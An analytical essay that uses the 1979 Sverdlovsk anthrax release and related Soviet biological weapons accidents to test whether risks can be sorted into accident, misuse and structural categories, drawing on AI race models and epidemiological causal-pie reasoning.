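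A third possible motive is advantage. Zilinskas quotes Brezhnev as telling the Politburo in 1971 that détente, the easing of tension with the West, was temporary. Brezhnev reportedly said that massive military programs would continue and that by the mid-1980s they would allow a foreign policy "designed to gain the upper hand". He was speaking of military programs in general, but a secret biological arsenal would have fitted the plan well. On this view, Soviet leaders expanded their biological program because the American withdrawal meant they could be the only ones with such weapons, and they would have done so even if they knew that Nixon had kept his word.

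The wider Cold War rivalry makes it more plausible that the Soviet Union sought biological weapons to gain an advantage. Soviet planners around 1970 believed they were behind in missile quality and in nuclear command and control. They had also fought border clashes with China in 1969, and Danilevich recalled three General Staff exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. A state can develop biological weapons to compensate for weakness elsewhere even if no rival has them.

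### What evidence would separate the explanations

The most useful documents would be Ovchinnikov's memorandum, the 1971 edict and the intelligence assessments that the leadership read before approving it. If those assessments reported a secret American program and the edict cited it, fear would be the best explanation. If the KGB privately reported that the Americans had stopped while its officers told laboratory staff the opposite, that explanation would be hard to defend. The papers could also show whether anyone used a report from Polyakov. Leitenberg has mentioned a CIA study, prompted by a comment from Pasechnik, of what Soviet officials thought after 1969. It would be worth comparing with the Soviet files.

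Budgets and war plans would also help show what drove the program. If scientists had promoted it for their own purposes, it should have spent heavily on new institutes and basic research and been slow to deliver usable weapons. If fear of attack drove it, more money should have gone to vaccines, detection and civilian protection. If the aim was advantage, the war plans should have assumed an unprepared enemy. The public record offers some support for the first two explanations. The new institutes got lavish support while the stockpiled weapons were still the old unmodified ones, and the defensive work was extensive. The third can't be tested this way because nobody outside Russia has seen the war plans.

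The program's response to changing circumstances is easier to observe. Leitenberg reports that military officials advised Yeltsin to continue it in January 1992, when the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia was asking Western governments for help. If fear of the Americans had driven the program, it should have shrunk as relations improved and no American program turned up. The officials' advice fits an organization protecting itself better than one reacting to a threat. But it is weak evidence about motives in 1971, because people can keep a program going for reasons other than the ones that started it.

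Two of Zilinskas's six factors directly concern rivalry, namely the habit of matching Western technology and the General Staff's comparison of Soviet strength with that of its enemies. Three others were an existing weapons program, a civilian industry that could hide a new one, and a good chance of keeping the secret. The sixth was the scientists' campaign, which combined domestic ambition with a claim about the Americans. Rivalry probably made the program acceptable to the people who approved it, while scientists and officers with something to gain seem to have determined when it grew and what it worked on. Wellerstein found runaway bureaucracy appealing but unconvincing as a complete explanation, which seems right.

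### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the measures one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. The second state arms in response, which seems to confirm the first state's fears, and both may end up worse off although neither wanted to attack. The political scientist John Herz introduced the term in 1950. In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that the danger is greatest when attack is easier than defense and when preparations for the two look alike.

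Biological research fits the second condition closely, so even a genuinely defensive program can frighten a neighbor. Nordmann (2008), in *The Tyranny of Experts*, argues that such misperception produced the first state programs. His case studies cover six countries, including the Soviet Union, between about 1920 and 1948. He hypothesizes that fear, ignorance and faulty intelligence analysis drove these programs more than military need did. His argument is more relevant to the period when the army founded the Sverdlovsk institute than to the 1971 decision.

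A ban with inspections should ease the dilemma, because a government that only wants to be safe can disarm if others do. Without inspections, it cannot tell compliance from successful cheating. The British draft of the BWC provided for on-site verification and prohibited research for weapons purposes. Leitenberg writes that the American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. Each government then had to judge the other by its reputation, intelligence reports and laboratories whose purpose was unclear. The treaty gave a Soviet officer who distrusted Nixon in 1972 no reason to change his mind.

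The ban could even make cheating more attractive. A government may not want to be the only one without the weapon if the other side is cheating, and a secret program gives it a monopoly if the other side is complying. A government that wants the monopoly will arm in both cases, and reassurance will not stop it. One that would prefer mutual disarmament will arm only if it expects the other side to cheat, so good inspections could be enough to dissuade it. Whether the Soviet case was a true security dilemma depends on which kind of government it was, and finding that out would require the same closed files.

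The case clearly differs from a typical security dilemma in one respect. A security dilemma usually escalates because each side sees the other's preparations and responds to them. The United States knew little about the Soviet expansion and did not restart its own weapons program in response, so any escalation after 1969 was only on the Soviet side.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition among AI developers might reduce safety even when they all dislike accidents. It suggests that the model could also apply to other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

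Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When µ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

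A team receives 1 if it wins and succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival wins and succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

In the simplest version no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that all the teams have the same safety level and one of them lowers its own by a very small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it now faces an extra risk of ε. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

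*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*), or complete safety if this comes to 1 or more.

With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety and the risk disappears. If enmity stays at 1 but each team knows the other's capability, the risk rises to two thirds, because a leader with a close rival has more reason to lower its safety level. Armstrong and colleagues found that greater enmity and more information about capabilities generally increase the danger. Adding teams usually does too, except in some cases where each team knows only its own capability.

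A lone team gains nothing by cutting safety, because it will win anyway. Applied literally to the years after 1969, the model would predict a perfectly safe Soviet program. But a lone team that wrongly believes it has a rival will behave as if *n* were 2, and in the example would accept a 50% risk of disaster. The model's most useful contribution to the Sverdlovsk case is to show that wrongly believing in a rival can be as dangerous as having one.

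Several of the model's other assumptions do not suit a secret state program. The model's race has a finish line, but the Soviet army had possessed anthrax weapons for years and would have won nothing by producing another batch in April 1979. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster and that the disaster is equally bad for every team. At Sverdlovsk, most of the dead were local residents, and the leaders who had approved the program could hide what had happened and carry on. Decision-makers who bear so little of the harm have a reason to accept danger even without a rival.

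The model also treats each team as a single decision-maker that chooses its own level of safety. The Politburo did not choose how many barriers stood between the anthrax and the street, and may never have asked. In the model, ignorance of capabilities makes the race safer because a team cannot tell that a competitor is close behind, but every team knows how many competitors it has. Soviet officials, by contrast, were uncertain whether they had a competitor at all, and secrecy allowed the belief that they did to persist.

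*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports one part of the structural argument. In a game about an idealized AI race, human players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, and players also took account of their opponent's earlier moves. Soviet planners who thought they were losing ground would have felt a similar temptation. However, they could not observe their opponent's moves, and running a factory is very different from choosing an option in a game.

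### From the General Staff to the night shift

For competition to have caused the release as well as the program, it would have had to affect what people did inside Compound 19. For example, the General Staff might have wanted a larger stockpile, leading the directorate in charge to set an output target and the plant to add shifts. Maintenance would then have had to fit into short breaks, filters would have clogged faster, and a supervisor who stopped the machines would have had to explain the lost production.

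There is evidence for only parts of this chain. Zilinskas's account of the institute's function is good evidence that the army expected it to produce, and the General Staff had great freedom to decide what forces it needed. The evidence for the shift work is the secondhand account in Alibek and Handelman. No public document gives an output target for the spring of 1979. Soviet industry generally worked to production plans, so there was probably a target, but that does not show that it was hard to meet or that anyone neglected a filter because of it. Even in Alibek's story, the missing logbook entry would have taken a minute to write and would have delayed the plant only briefly.

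The lack of an outside inspector has better support. The BWC provided for none, and inside the Soviet Union secrecy kept out most people who might have asked questions. Zilinskas thinks only a few members of the General Staff knew about the biological program around 1970. An independent safety authority cannot examine a plant if it is not allowed to know what the plant is for. The organization that ran the machines therefore had to do any checks on the filters itself, though it also had the strongest interest in keeping the machines running.

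Rivalry was one reason for this secrecy, and after 1975 the treaty violation was another. But secrecy did not determine how well the army contained its spores. General Lebedinsky's joke about the glass at a Biopreparat plant, if Alibek remembered it correctly, shows that the two parts of the program had different standards of containment though they faced the same foreign enemy. That shared pressure cannot explain the difference, which probably came from the army's habits and Biopreparat's newer buildings.

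### An accident without competitive pressure?

In *Organizational Risks*, a chapter of their overview of catastrophic AI risks, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) use Sverdlovsk to argue that disasters can happen even where competition is weak and nobody is malicious, which is almost the opposite of the arms-race argument. They list the release alongside the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. In their account, a procedural failure and poor maintenance caused the anthrax leak at a state-run facility that was not under "significant competitive pressures".

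Hendrycks and colleagues give no source for that last claim, and state ownership does not support it. A state-owned weapons plant has no commercial competitors, but it exists because its government has military rivals. They also write as if investigations had established the procedural failure, but the cause of the release is still unconfirmed.

Their *Challenger* example has a similar weakness. They say competitive pressure was absent because the space race had largely faded, but they also blame a culture that put the pace of launches ahead of safety. An organization can feel pressure from a schedule long after the rivalry behind it has weakened. Something like that may have happened at Compound 19, where a factory founded during a real arms race kept working after the other side had left the race.

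The classification by Hendrycks and colleagues is more convincing than the reason they give for it. Nobody has produced evidence that a demand for more anthrax, or fear of falling behind, led anyone to run the plant without a filter. The failures described in accounts of the filter could have occurred in an organization with no rivals. The remedies that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, such as a stronger safety culture and a questioning attitude among staff, might have kept the spores inside the building but would not have changed the decision to make anthrax weapons there. Rivalry explains that decision much better than it explains the escape, even if both would have happened without it.

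## When accidents fed the weapons program

A second rivalry, between the Soviet army and Biopreparat, shaped what happened after the release. The release embarrassed the army, and Biopreparat used the opportunity to take control of anthrax production. The accident thus helped to create a new weapons plant in Kazakhstan.

### From Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk

Alibek and Handelman describe a secret decree in which Leonid Brezhnev ordered the transfer of weapons-making equipment and materials from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk, a small Biopreparat site in northern Kazakhstan. They date the decree to 1981 in one chapter and to 1982 in the next. Compound 19 officially stopped producing anthrax but kept doing research and storing weapons.

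Alibek, then a major in his early thirties, asked to run the new plant. Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, sent him as deputy director, and within a month he had replaced the colonel in charge. An elderly general from the army's biological directorate warned him that Biopreparat was building a "monument" and that he would be the one to dismantle it.

The first of 65 army technicians and scientists arrived from Sverdlovsk in 1983. The group included the officer whom colleagues blamed for the leak. Alibek learned this in 1984, when another officer taunted the man about it in Alibek's office. Nobody had punished the accused officer or told Alibek, his new director, about the accusation. Alibek witnessed this scene himself, so it is better evidence than his secondhand story of the missing filter, although the accused man left without saying what he had done.

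Alibek thought the army had avoided a thorough inquiry because it would have raised awkward questions even inside the Soviet government. A lieutenant colonel also told him that a container of anthrax had fallen open at Compound 19 in the year after the release, and that the men present had cleaned up without telling their superiors. If so, staff left an accident unreported even after the earlier release had killed people in the city.

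The planners of Stepnogorsk learned from Sverdlovsk. They chose a remote site and cleared the vegetation around it, partly as a precaution against escaping germs. But the KGB also tightened security, and several thousand workers at the pesticide and fertilizer factory sharing the compound could not know what their new neighbors were doing. The move took anthrax production out of a large city but exposed a different group of people to the danger, again without their consent.

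In a second account, *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*, Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov (1999) report that construction began in 1982 and that key specialists and equipment came from Sverdlovsk between 1984 and 1987. The staff grew from 350 in 1984 to about 800 in 1991. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile of the site, *Joint Stock Company "Biomedpreparat-Engineering Center"*, gives a similar account but lists their paper among its sources, so it adds little independent support. It also records that the US government later paid to dismantle the plant. There is therefore no doubt that the plant existed, but Moscow's reasons for building it are less certain, because the decree is still secret and Alibek saw only the parts that concerned his own duties.

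Whether the accident enlarged the program depends on how one measures it. In a conversation published by the American television series NOVA, Alibek named four major Soviet anthrax plants, at Kurgan, Penza, Sverdlovsk and Stepnogorsk. If Stepnogorsk simply replaced Sverdlovsk, the number of active plants stayed the same. Stepnogorsk was also one of the program's six standby plants and never ran at full capacity. But the program gained a modern factory and hundreds of staff. Bozheyeva and colleagues credit Alibek's team with developing, by 1988, the deadliest anthrax agent in the Soviet arsenal.

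Biopreparat might have built such a plant even without the release, because a successful earlier project had made Kalinin influential and relations with the West were at their worst in decades. But the release probably determined when the expansion came and which organization ran it. The sequence began with an accident and ended with misuse, in the sense of preparation, because the BWC had prohibited such plants since 1975.

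Soviet officials had also moved a weapons institute after an earlier accident. In 1937 Abram Berlin, deputy director of the army's biological institute outside Moscow, unknowingly caught plague while working on a vaccine. He traveled to Moscow to report on his progress and infected two other people, and all three died. According to Zilinskas, Kremlin officials decided that the institute had endangered Moscow and moved it to an island about 350 kilometers away, where the army also had a test ground for biological weapons. The move made another outbreak in Moscow less likely and allowed the weapons research to continue. The official response resembled that in the Stepnogorsk case, but no treaty prohibited the research at the time.

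### Smallpox in Aralsk

In August 1971 a 24-year-old fisheries scientist returned from a research cruise to her home in Aralsk, a Soviet port on the Aral Sea, with a fever and later developed a rash. She had smallpox, which the Soviet Union had not seen for a decade. Her nine-year-old brother fell ill next, followed by eight other people. Three of the ten patients died, a 23-year-old woman and two infants, all unvaccinated.

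Once doctors recognized the outbreak, the authorities contained it by vaccinating nearly 50,000 residents in less than two weeks, isolating hundreds of people and stopping almost all traffic in and out of the city. They did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO), although an international agreement required them to.

The Soviet physicians who investigated thought the scientist had probably caught the disease ashore at one of the ports her ship visited. They also considered whether travelers or goods had brought it from Afghanistan, where smallpox was still circulating. Their secret report became public in English only in 2002, in Tucker and Zilinskas's *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*. The editors thought the outbreak probably came from a test on Vozrozhdeniye Island, the army's biological weapons proving ground in the Aral Sea. The physicians either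 did not know about the tests or could not mention them.

Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, made the detailed case that a weapons test caused the outbreak. The first patient told him by telephone that she had never gone ashore during the cruise, and the ship had passed near the island at about the right time for her to become infected. Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy health minister, had given the same explanation to a Moscow newspaper in 2001.

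Burgasov is a poor witness. He helped present the false tainted-meat story about Sverdlovsk to American audiences in 1988, and he wrongly remembered that everyone infected in Aralsk had died. But admitting to a secret weapons test did not obviously serve his interests, so this claim is somewhat easier to believe than the tainted-meat story.

Zelicoff's analysis drew mixed responses from the specialists whose commentaries Tucker and Zilinskas collected. Jack Woodall, an infectious disease researcher in Brazil, saw no reason for the patient to lie about staying aboard. But he pointed out that smallpox had begun spreading from Afghanistan into neighboring countries in 1970, and that Soviet officials routinely hid epidemics, so their silence did not imply a weapon. He concluded that the evidence was insufficient to determine whether the infection came from a port or from a test on the island.

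D. A. Henderson, who had directed the WHO's smallpox eradication campaign, called Zelicoff's analysis flawed. He objected mainly to the suggestion that the virus was unusually dangerous or could resist the vaccine, but he accepted the outbreak as further evidence of Soviet work on a smallpox weapon. Serguei Popov, a former Biopreparat scientist, supported Zelicoff and said the army had tested such a weapon on the island in the early 1970s. Biopreparat did not exist in 1971, so Popov presumably heard about any test that year from others.

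Geneticists might settle the question if they could compare preserved tissue from the victims, or a stored sample of the virus, with Afghan strains. Until then, a weapons test looks like the better explanation because the patient's own account is evidence against an infection in port. This explanation is much less secure than the one for the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which several independent records support.

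If a weapons test caused the outbreak, soldiers released the virus deliberately and infected a passing scientist by accident. The weapons work was lawful because the BWC had not yet opened for signature. If she caught the disease in port, it was a natural outbreak that officials concealed.

There is little evidence that the Aralsk outbreak contributed directly to later weapons work. The Los Angeles Times (2002) quotes Burgasov as saying he telephoned KGB head Yuri Andropov to tell him about the smallpox "recipe" from the island, which suggests he treated the outbreak partly as news about a weapon. Popov mentions a mid-1970s program to improve the smallpox weapon but does not say the outbreak influenced it.

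Keeping the outbreak secret may have helped the program more. A report to the WHO in the autumn of 1971 could have prompted questions about the island while governments were still working on the BWC. Tucker and Zilinskas found no sign that American intelligence had noticed the outbreak.

### The death of Nikolai Ustinov

Nikolai Ustinov headed a division at Vector, Biopreparat's virus institute in Siberia. He pricked himself with a needle carrying Marburg virus, which causes an often fatal hemorrhagic fever, and died on 30 April 1988. Tucker and Zilinskas attribute this account to a Soviet weapons scientist who spoke to Zilinskas in 1999 and asked not to be named. They also describe a second worker who caught the same strain in 1990 and survived. The evidence for that case is better, because a Russian medical journal published a report on it in 1994.

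After Ustinov's death, weapons scientists reportedly used material from the accident in their work. The claim comes from Alibek, who was then a senior manager in Moscow and could have learned of it through official channels, but it needs confirmation from someone who worked at Vector. The infection in 1990 shows that Vector was still handling the strain, but does not confirm his claim.

Alibek also tells a similar story about an earlier anthrax leak at Kirov, home of the army's leading biological weapons institute. Alibek and Handelman write that the anthrax strain chosen for the Stepnogorsk plant was discovered in Kirov in 1953. This does not prove there was a leak, since the institute was an obvious place to find or identify a new strain. Alibek was a small child at the time and must have heard the story from others, so the evidence is too weak to treat the leak as established.

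Ustinov's infection was an accident in the ordinary sense, and it killed a specialist who knew he was handling something dangerous. It was also connected with misuse, because it happened inside a program that violated the BWC. If Alibek is right about the material, the connection is closer, because the accident gave the program something it could use. The Sverdlovsk accident instead changed who controlled production and where it took place.

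### An accident without a weapons program

A later fatal accident at Vector closely resembled Ustinov's. The Moscow Times (2019) linked to a May 2004 New York Times report about a Russian scientist who died in an Ebola accident at the "former weapons lab" after pricking herself with a needle during research toward a vaccine. But her research had a peaceful purpose, and there is no evidence that anyone used the accident to advance a weapon.

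"Accident" adequately describes the 2004 death. It raises questions about needles, training and emergency treatment, which an institute doing lawful work can discuss with outsiders. After Ustinov's death in 1988, a full public investigation would have had to explain why Vector was working with the virus. A safety inspector who looked only at the two injuries might have recommended the same precautions for both laboratories, but in 1988 those precautions would have made illegal weapons work safer for the people doing it.

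Even an accident in peaceful research can later help a weapons program. Scientists discovered Marburg virus in 1967, after it infected workers in West Germany and Yugoslavia who had handled monkeys or monkey tissue in vaccine laboratories. Seven people died. Doctors needed to publish what they had found, and two decades later Ustinov was working with the virus for the Soviet weapons program.

### When to fix the label

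Suppose an analyst had learned in May 1979 exactly what had happened at Compound 19 and correctly classified the release as an accident. The analyst might then have recommended moving the plant away from the city, which is roughly what Brezhnev ordered two or three years later. The move was a sensible response to an accident, but it also gave an illegal program a new factory.

One could object that Brezhnev's decree was a separate event, since he could have closed the anthrax operation instead. Lawyers often treat someone else's free and deliberate decision as breaking the chain of responsibility from an earlier mistake. On this view, the release was an accident, the construction of Stepnogorsk was misuse, and each event still fits a single category. That is a fair way to assign blame, since the shift supervisor in Sverdlovsk was not responsible for what Brezhnev later signed.

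A catalog that lists the deaths in Sverdlovsk and the factory at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, as unconnected entries would omit the fact that the release helped bring about the factory. Anyone using it to estimate the harm from laboratory accidents would count the deaths but miss the factory. A record of the release should keep the original label, give the date it was assigned, and link to the decree and the factory.

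The Aralsk outbreak was reclassified thirty years later because new evidence emerged about its source. A catalog that permanently labeled each event when people fell ill would still list it as smallpox caught in port. The Sverdlovsk release needs a different kind of revision, because its origin can stay classified as an accident even as its consequences accumulate.

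## The argument that no single category can hold the case

Anyone who keeps "accident" as the label for the release needs a reason to prefer it to "misuse" or "structural". Critics of single-category sorting can argue that no such reason exists:

1. The release meets the definitions of accident, misuse and structural risk.
2. The failed filtration, the weapons program and the superpower rivalry were each a but-for cause of the deaths. Take away any one of them, and the deaths would not have happened.
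3. No neutral rule picks out one of several but-for causes as the one that counts.
4. People trying to prevent similar deaths need to know about all of these causes.

If all four premises are true, filing the release under one category is arbitrary and discards information that prevention needs.

### Definitions and but-for causes

The first premise depends on broad definitions. "Accident" fits in the sense of unintended harm. "Misuse" fits only if preparing a banned weapon counts as well as using one. "Structural" is harder to apply, because some definitions seem to exclude ordinary accidents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. It defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several parties that changing one person's behavior or one system's safety controls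 would not have prevented. If the filter story is true, a single logbook entry would have prevented the release of 2 April, so the release was not structural under this definition.

One can reply that the entry would have prevented only that release, and that a plant relying on one set of clogging filters could easily have leaked on another day. On this view, the release was an accident, while the continuing danger of a release was partly structural. This distinction is reasonable, but it weakens the first premise, which requires all three labels to fit the same thing.

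The structural label is even harder to defend if the Soviet state is counted as a single actor. The leadership could have removed the danger on its own by ending its offensive biological weapons program, as Nixon had done in the United States. Defending the label requires showing that any leadership in the same position would have kept the program, and the evidence on Soviet motives is too mixed to show that.

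The second premise is strongest for the filtration, because spores could not have reached the city without some failure of containment, whatever the staff did that day. The weapons program is a probable but-for cause, though a vaccine laboratory on the same site might also have leaked. The premise is weakest for rivalry. If ambitious scientists or a wish for military advantage would have kept the program going anyway, rivalry was not a but-for cause, and the case falls into two categories instead of three. The argument still works with two, but the lesson for prevention changes, because reassuring a frightened government would have achieved little.

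The but-for test can also miss real causes. Suppose that fear of the Americans, lobbying by scientists and the wish for advantage would each have been enough to sustain the program. Removing any one of them would not have ended it, so the test would count none of them as a cause. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use a looser definition that also covers factors without which the event would have happened later. Under that definition, rivalry would be a cause even if it only brought the program forward, but so would any official who processed the paperwork faster and so brought it forward.

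### Last cause, first cause, worst intention

The simplest way to choose among several causes is to pick the last one before the harm. Francis Bacon defended this rule in law, arguing that judging "the causes of causes" would be an infinite task. It has also appealed to marine insurers, who have many claims to settle and want to settle them quickly.

Rothman and Greenland use a light switch to explain why people single out one cause. People think the switch causes the light because it is usually the last thing to change. The wiring matters just as much, but nobody thinks about it once it is in place. At Compound 19 the anthrax, like the wiring, had been in place for years, so most retellings focus on what the staff did with the filter.

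Under a strict last-cause rule, the cause at Sverdlovsk was the wind, which carried the spores over the southern districts and fits none of the categories. An analyst could look instead for the last human act. In Alibek's version this was the night manager's order to start the machines, and in the *Izvestiya* version it was a worker's failure to turn on the filters. Both versions support "accident". But some victims fell ill late enough that a warning might have saved them. If officers knew of the leak, the last human act before those deaths was the decision to keep quiet. The rule would then put some victims of the same cloud under "accident" and others under "misuse".

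A first-cause rule has the opposite problem, because the causal chain has no obvious beginning. Visual Expert, a human-factors consultant's website, says that investigators stop tracing causes when they reach one that needs no further explanation for their purpose. For Sverdlovsk, an analyst could stop at 1928, when the Soviet program began, before any arms race or ban on possession. An analyst who stops in the late 1940s, when the army set up its institute in the city, finds a real arms race and will probably choose "structural". Stopping at the 1971 edict or the treaty's entry into force in 1975 favors "misuse".

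One could also label an event by the worst intention behind it. This is morally appealing because it keeps a government from describing the consequences of an illegal program as bad luck. A reader of Clarke and Whittlestone's forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) suggested a scale borrowed from law that could serve this purpose. It runs from intended harm through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to accidents that nobody could have expected.

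Sverdlovsk is hard to classify because the people with the worst intentions did not intend the release. Soviet leaders wanted a weapon, but many of them may never have thought about a leak. If the rule counts intentions toward any part of the case, the case is misuse. If it counts only intentions toward the leak, nobody was worse than reckless. The release would not count as an accident on the legal scale either, because anyone who knew what the filters were for could have foreseen the danger.

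### How death certificates settle the matter

Statisticians face the same problem when someone dies of several causes at once, and they have solved it by agreeing on a rule. According to WHO's *Cause of death*, an international conference decided in 1948 that the main statistics should count each death under its underlying cause. The *International Classification of Diseases* (2010), the WHO manual for coding deaths, defines the underlying cause as the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death or, for an accident or act of violence, the circumstances that produced the fatal injury.

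The doctor writes the chain of causes on the death certificate, with the immediate cause on the top line and the earliest on the lowest line used. One of the manual's examples lists traumatic shock, then multiple fractures, then a pedestrian hit by a truck. The coder selects the collision. The manual's reason for this choice is that the most effective public health measure is to prevent the first cause from operating.

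Some certificates do not show a clear chain of causes, and the manual describes its rules for these as "somewhat arbitrary". For example, if a doctor lists a stroke and then hypertensive heart disease on the same line as causes of a fatal pneumonia, the coder must choose the stroke because it comes first. WHO now offers software that applies the rules, so two offices with identical certificates should reach the same answer.

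A cause-of-death coder would record a death in Sverdlovsk as inhalation anthrax without asking why the spores were in the air, just as coders do not ask why a truck driver failed to brake before a fatal crash. This rule works because governments have agreed where to stop tracing causes when they count deaths. It does not show that the disease was a more important cause than the missing filter.

The certificate also records the other causes. Under a definition that the World Health Assembly adopted in 1967, doctors must list every condition that led or contributed to the death. Risk analysts could similarly agree to label each event by, say, the last human failure, and list the remaining causes beside it. The third premise would still be true, because the label would rest on a convention rather than a discovery about causation. But the conclusion would lose much of its force, because analysts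 would still record the other causes.

### Why shares of causation can exceed 100%

Epidemiologists have a well-developed account of why labeling an event by its largest contributing factor often fails, even though it sounds less arbitrary than any of these conventions. In 1976 the American epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed what is now called the component-cause model. *Educational note*, an article on types of causes, quotes his definition of a cause as an act, event or state of nature that "initiates or permits" a sequence ending in the effect. The word "permits" suits Sverdlovsk, because a missing filter lets anthrax out but does not produce it.

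In Rothman's model, a sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce an outcome, and each condition is a component cause. Epidemiologists often draw the set as a pie, with the components as slices. If any component is missing, that set does not produce the outcome, although a different set might.

The components of a single cause can occur years apart. In Rothman and Greenland's example, a head injury permanently disturbs a person's balance, and many years later the person slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice are both components of the cause of the fracture. Similarly, a 1940s decision to make anthrax and a failed filter in 1979 could both be components of the cause of the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

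The causal pie for Sverdlovsk would also include running machinery, the wind on 2 April and unprotected people in its path. Rivalry, if it counts, belongs further back, as one reason the anthrax was there. Because the deaths required all of these components, none of them can be said to have contributed most to this single event.

Analysts can compare how much each cause contributes across many cases, but the shares overlap. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with hypothetical yearly rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people. The rate is 1 among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. Without smoking, the last group's rate would fall from 12 to 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of its cases. Without alcohol, the rate would fall from 12 to 4, so drinking accounts for 67%. The two shares add up to 142%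 because some cases required both habits and count toward both shares.

The percentages assigned to each cause of an event can add up to more than 100%, with no upper limit. *The causal pie model*, an article that applies Rothman's idea to evolutionary biology, gives the example of the lights in a house. They need bulbs, wires, switches, a power grid and a power source. Each is fully necessary, so the five together give "500% causality".

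Even leading researchers have presented such figures as parts of a whole. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, discusses a famous 1981 table in which Richard Doll and Richard Peto estimated the percentage of American cancer deaths due to each cause. Their best estimates added up to 97%, so they looked like parts of a single total. Doll and Peto knew that causes could overlap, but chose to ignore this and hoped that readers would not add up the figures. In 1985 Peto published almost the same numbers with a total of "200 or more".

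How much a cause seems to contribute also depends on which cases the analyst compares. Rothman and Greenland describe chickens that develop yellow shanks only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will think the trait is genetic, while one who keeps only the susceptible breed and varies the feed will blame the diet. Krieger quotes a similar remark by the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, lung cancer would look like a genetic disease.

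Every Soviet weapons site operated under the same superpower rivalry. An analyst who compared only those sites would find that equipment and management explained why one leaked and another did not, and would conclude that leaks were accidents. Comparing the Soviet Union with the United States in the 1970s would draw attention to the Soviet decision to keep a weapons program. The effect of rivalry would be hard to see in either comparison, because both countries were part of it.

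*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes "causal pie weights" as one way to make the shares total exactly 100%. But these weights divide the cases of a disease among classes of pies, not among the slices within a pie. The Sverdlovsk release was one event with one pie, so that pie would receive the entire 100%, and the weights would not settle the choice between the filter and the weapons program.

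### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate the overlap for a risk like the one at Sverdlovsk. Suppose a country has a 0.8 probability of running an anthrax weapons program if it has a superpower rival and 0.3 if it does not. If the program exists, its plant has a yearly leak probability of 0.02 when competition makes the staff hurry and 0.005 without rivalry. Sound filters reduce this probability to 0.002, whether or not the staff hurry.

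The yearly risk is the probability that the program exists multiplied by the probability of a leak if it does. At the start this is 0.8 × 0.02, or 0.016.

| Change | Program exists | Leak per year if it does | Yearly risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.0160 | – |
| Remove the rivalry | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.0015 | 91% |
| Install sound filters | 0.8 | 0.002 | 0.0016 | 90% |
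| End the program | 0 | – | 0 | 100% |
| Remove the rivalry and install sound filters | 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.0006 | 96% |

The reductions in risk from making each of the three changes alone add up to 281%. The total exceeds 100% because the changes overlap. Removing the rivalry would also prevent most of the leaks that sound filters would prevent. Once the filters are in place, removing the rivalry takes away only another 6% of the original risk.

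Under the largest-contribution rule, the case counts as "misuse" because ending the program would reduce the risk the most. But that reduction is 100% only because this kind of leak cannot happen without the program. Cutting off the plant's electricity might also reduce the risk by 100%, and nobody would classify the release as an electrical risk.

Game theorists would make the shares add up by taking the three changes in every possible order and averaging the risk each removes when its turn comes. This average, called the Shapley value after the economist Lloyd Shapley, gives the program about 38% and the rivalry and the filters about 31% each. Such shares may be a fair way to divide a bill, but they are a poor guide to prevention, because installing the filters would remove 90% of the risk even though their share is only about 31%.

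The result for rivalry also depends heavily on historical assumptions. If domestic ambition had a 0.7 probability of keeping the program going without a rival, and competition never made the staff hurry, removing the rivalry would cut the risk from 0.016 to 0.014, a reduction of about 13% instead of 91%. The figures for sound filters and for ending the program would not change. The case for a structural label therefore depends on disputed Soviet motives and undocumented pressure inside the plant.

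All these percentages are answers to "what if?" questions. *Unraveling Causality*, a 2025 review of methods in epidemiology, distinguishes these from the question "why does it happen?", which Rothman's model addresses. Explaining why the people of Sverdlovsk died requires the whole pie of causes. The percentages are useful for deciding what to change, because they show how much each change would help without requiring a decision about which cause was the real one.

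The example also distinguishes the release from the risk of a release. With a leak probability of 0.02 a year, a plant that runs for 30 years has about a 45% chance of leaking at least once. A supervisor who remembers one logbook entry prevents one leak, but the probability the following year is still 0.02.

### Where to intervene

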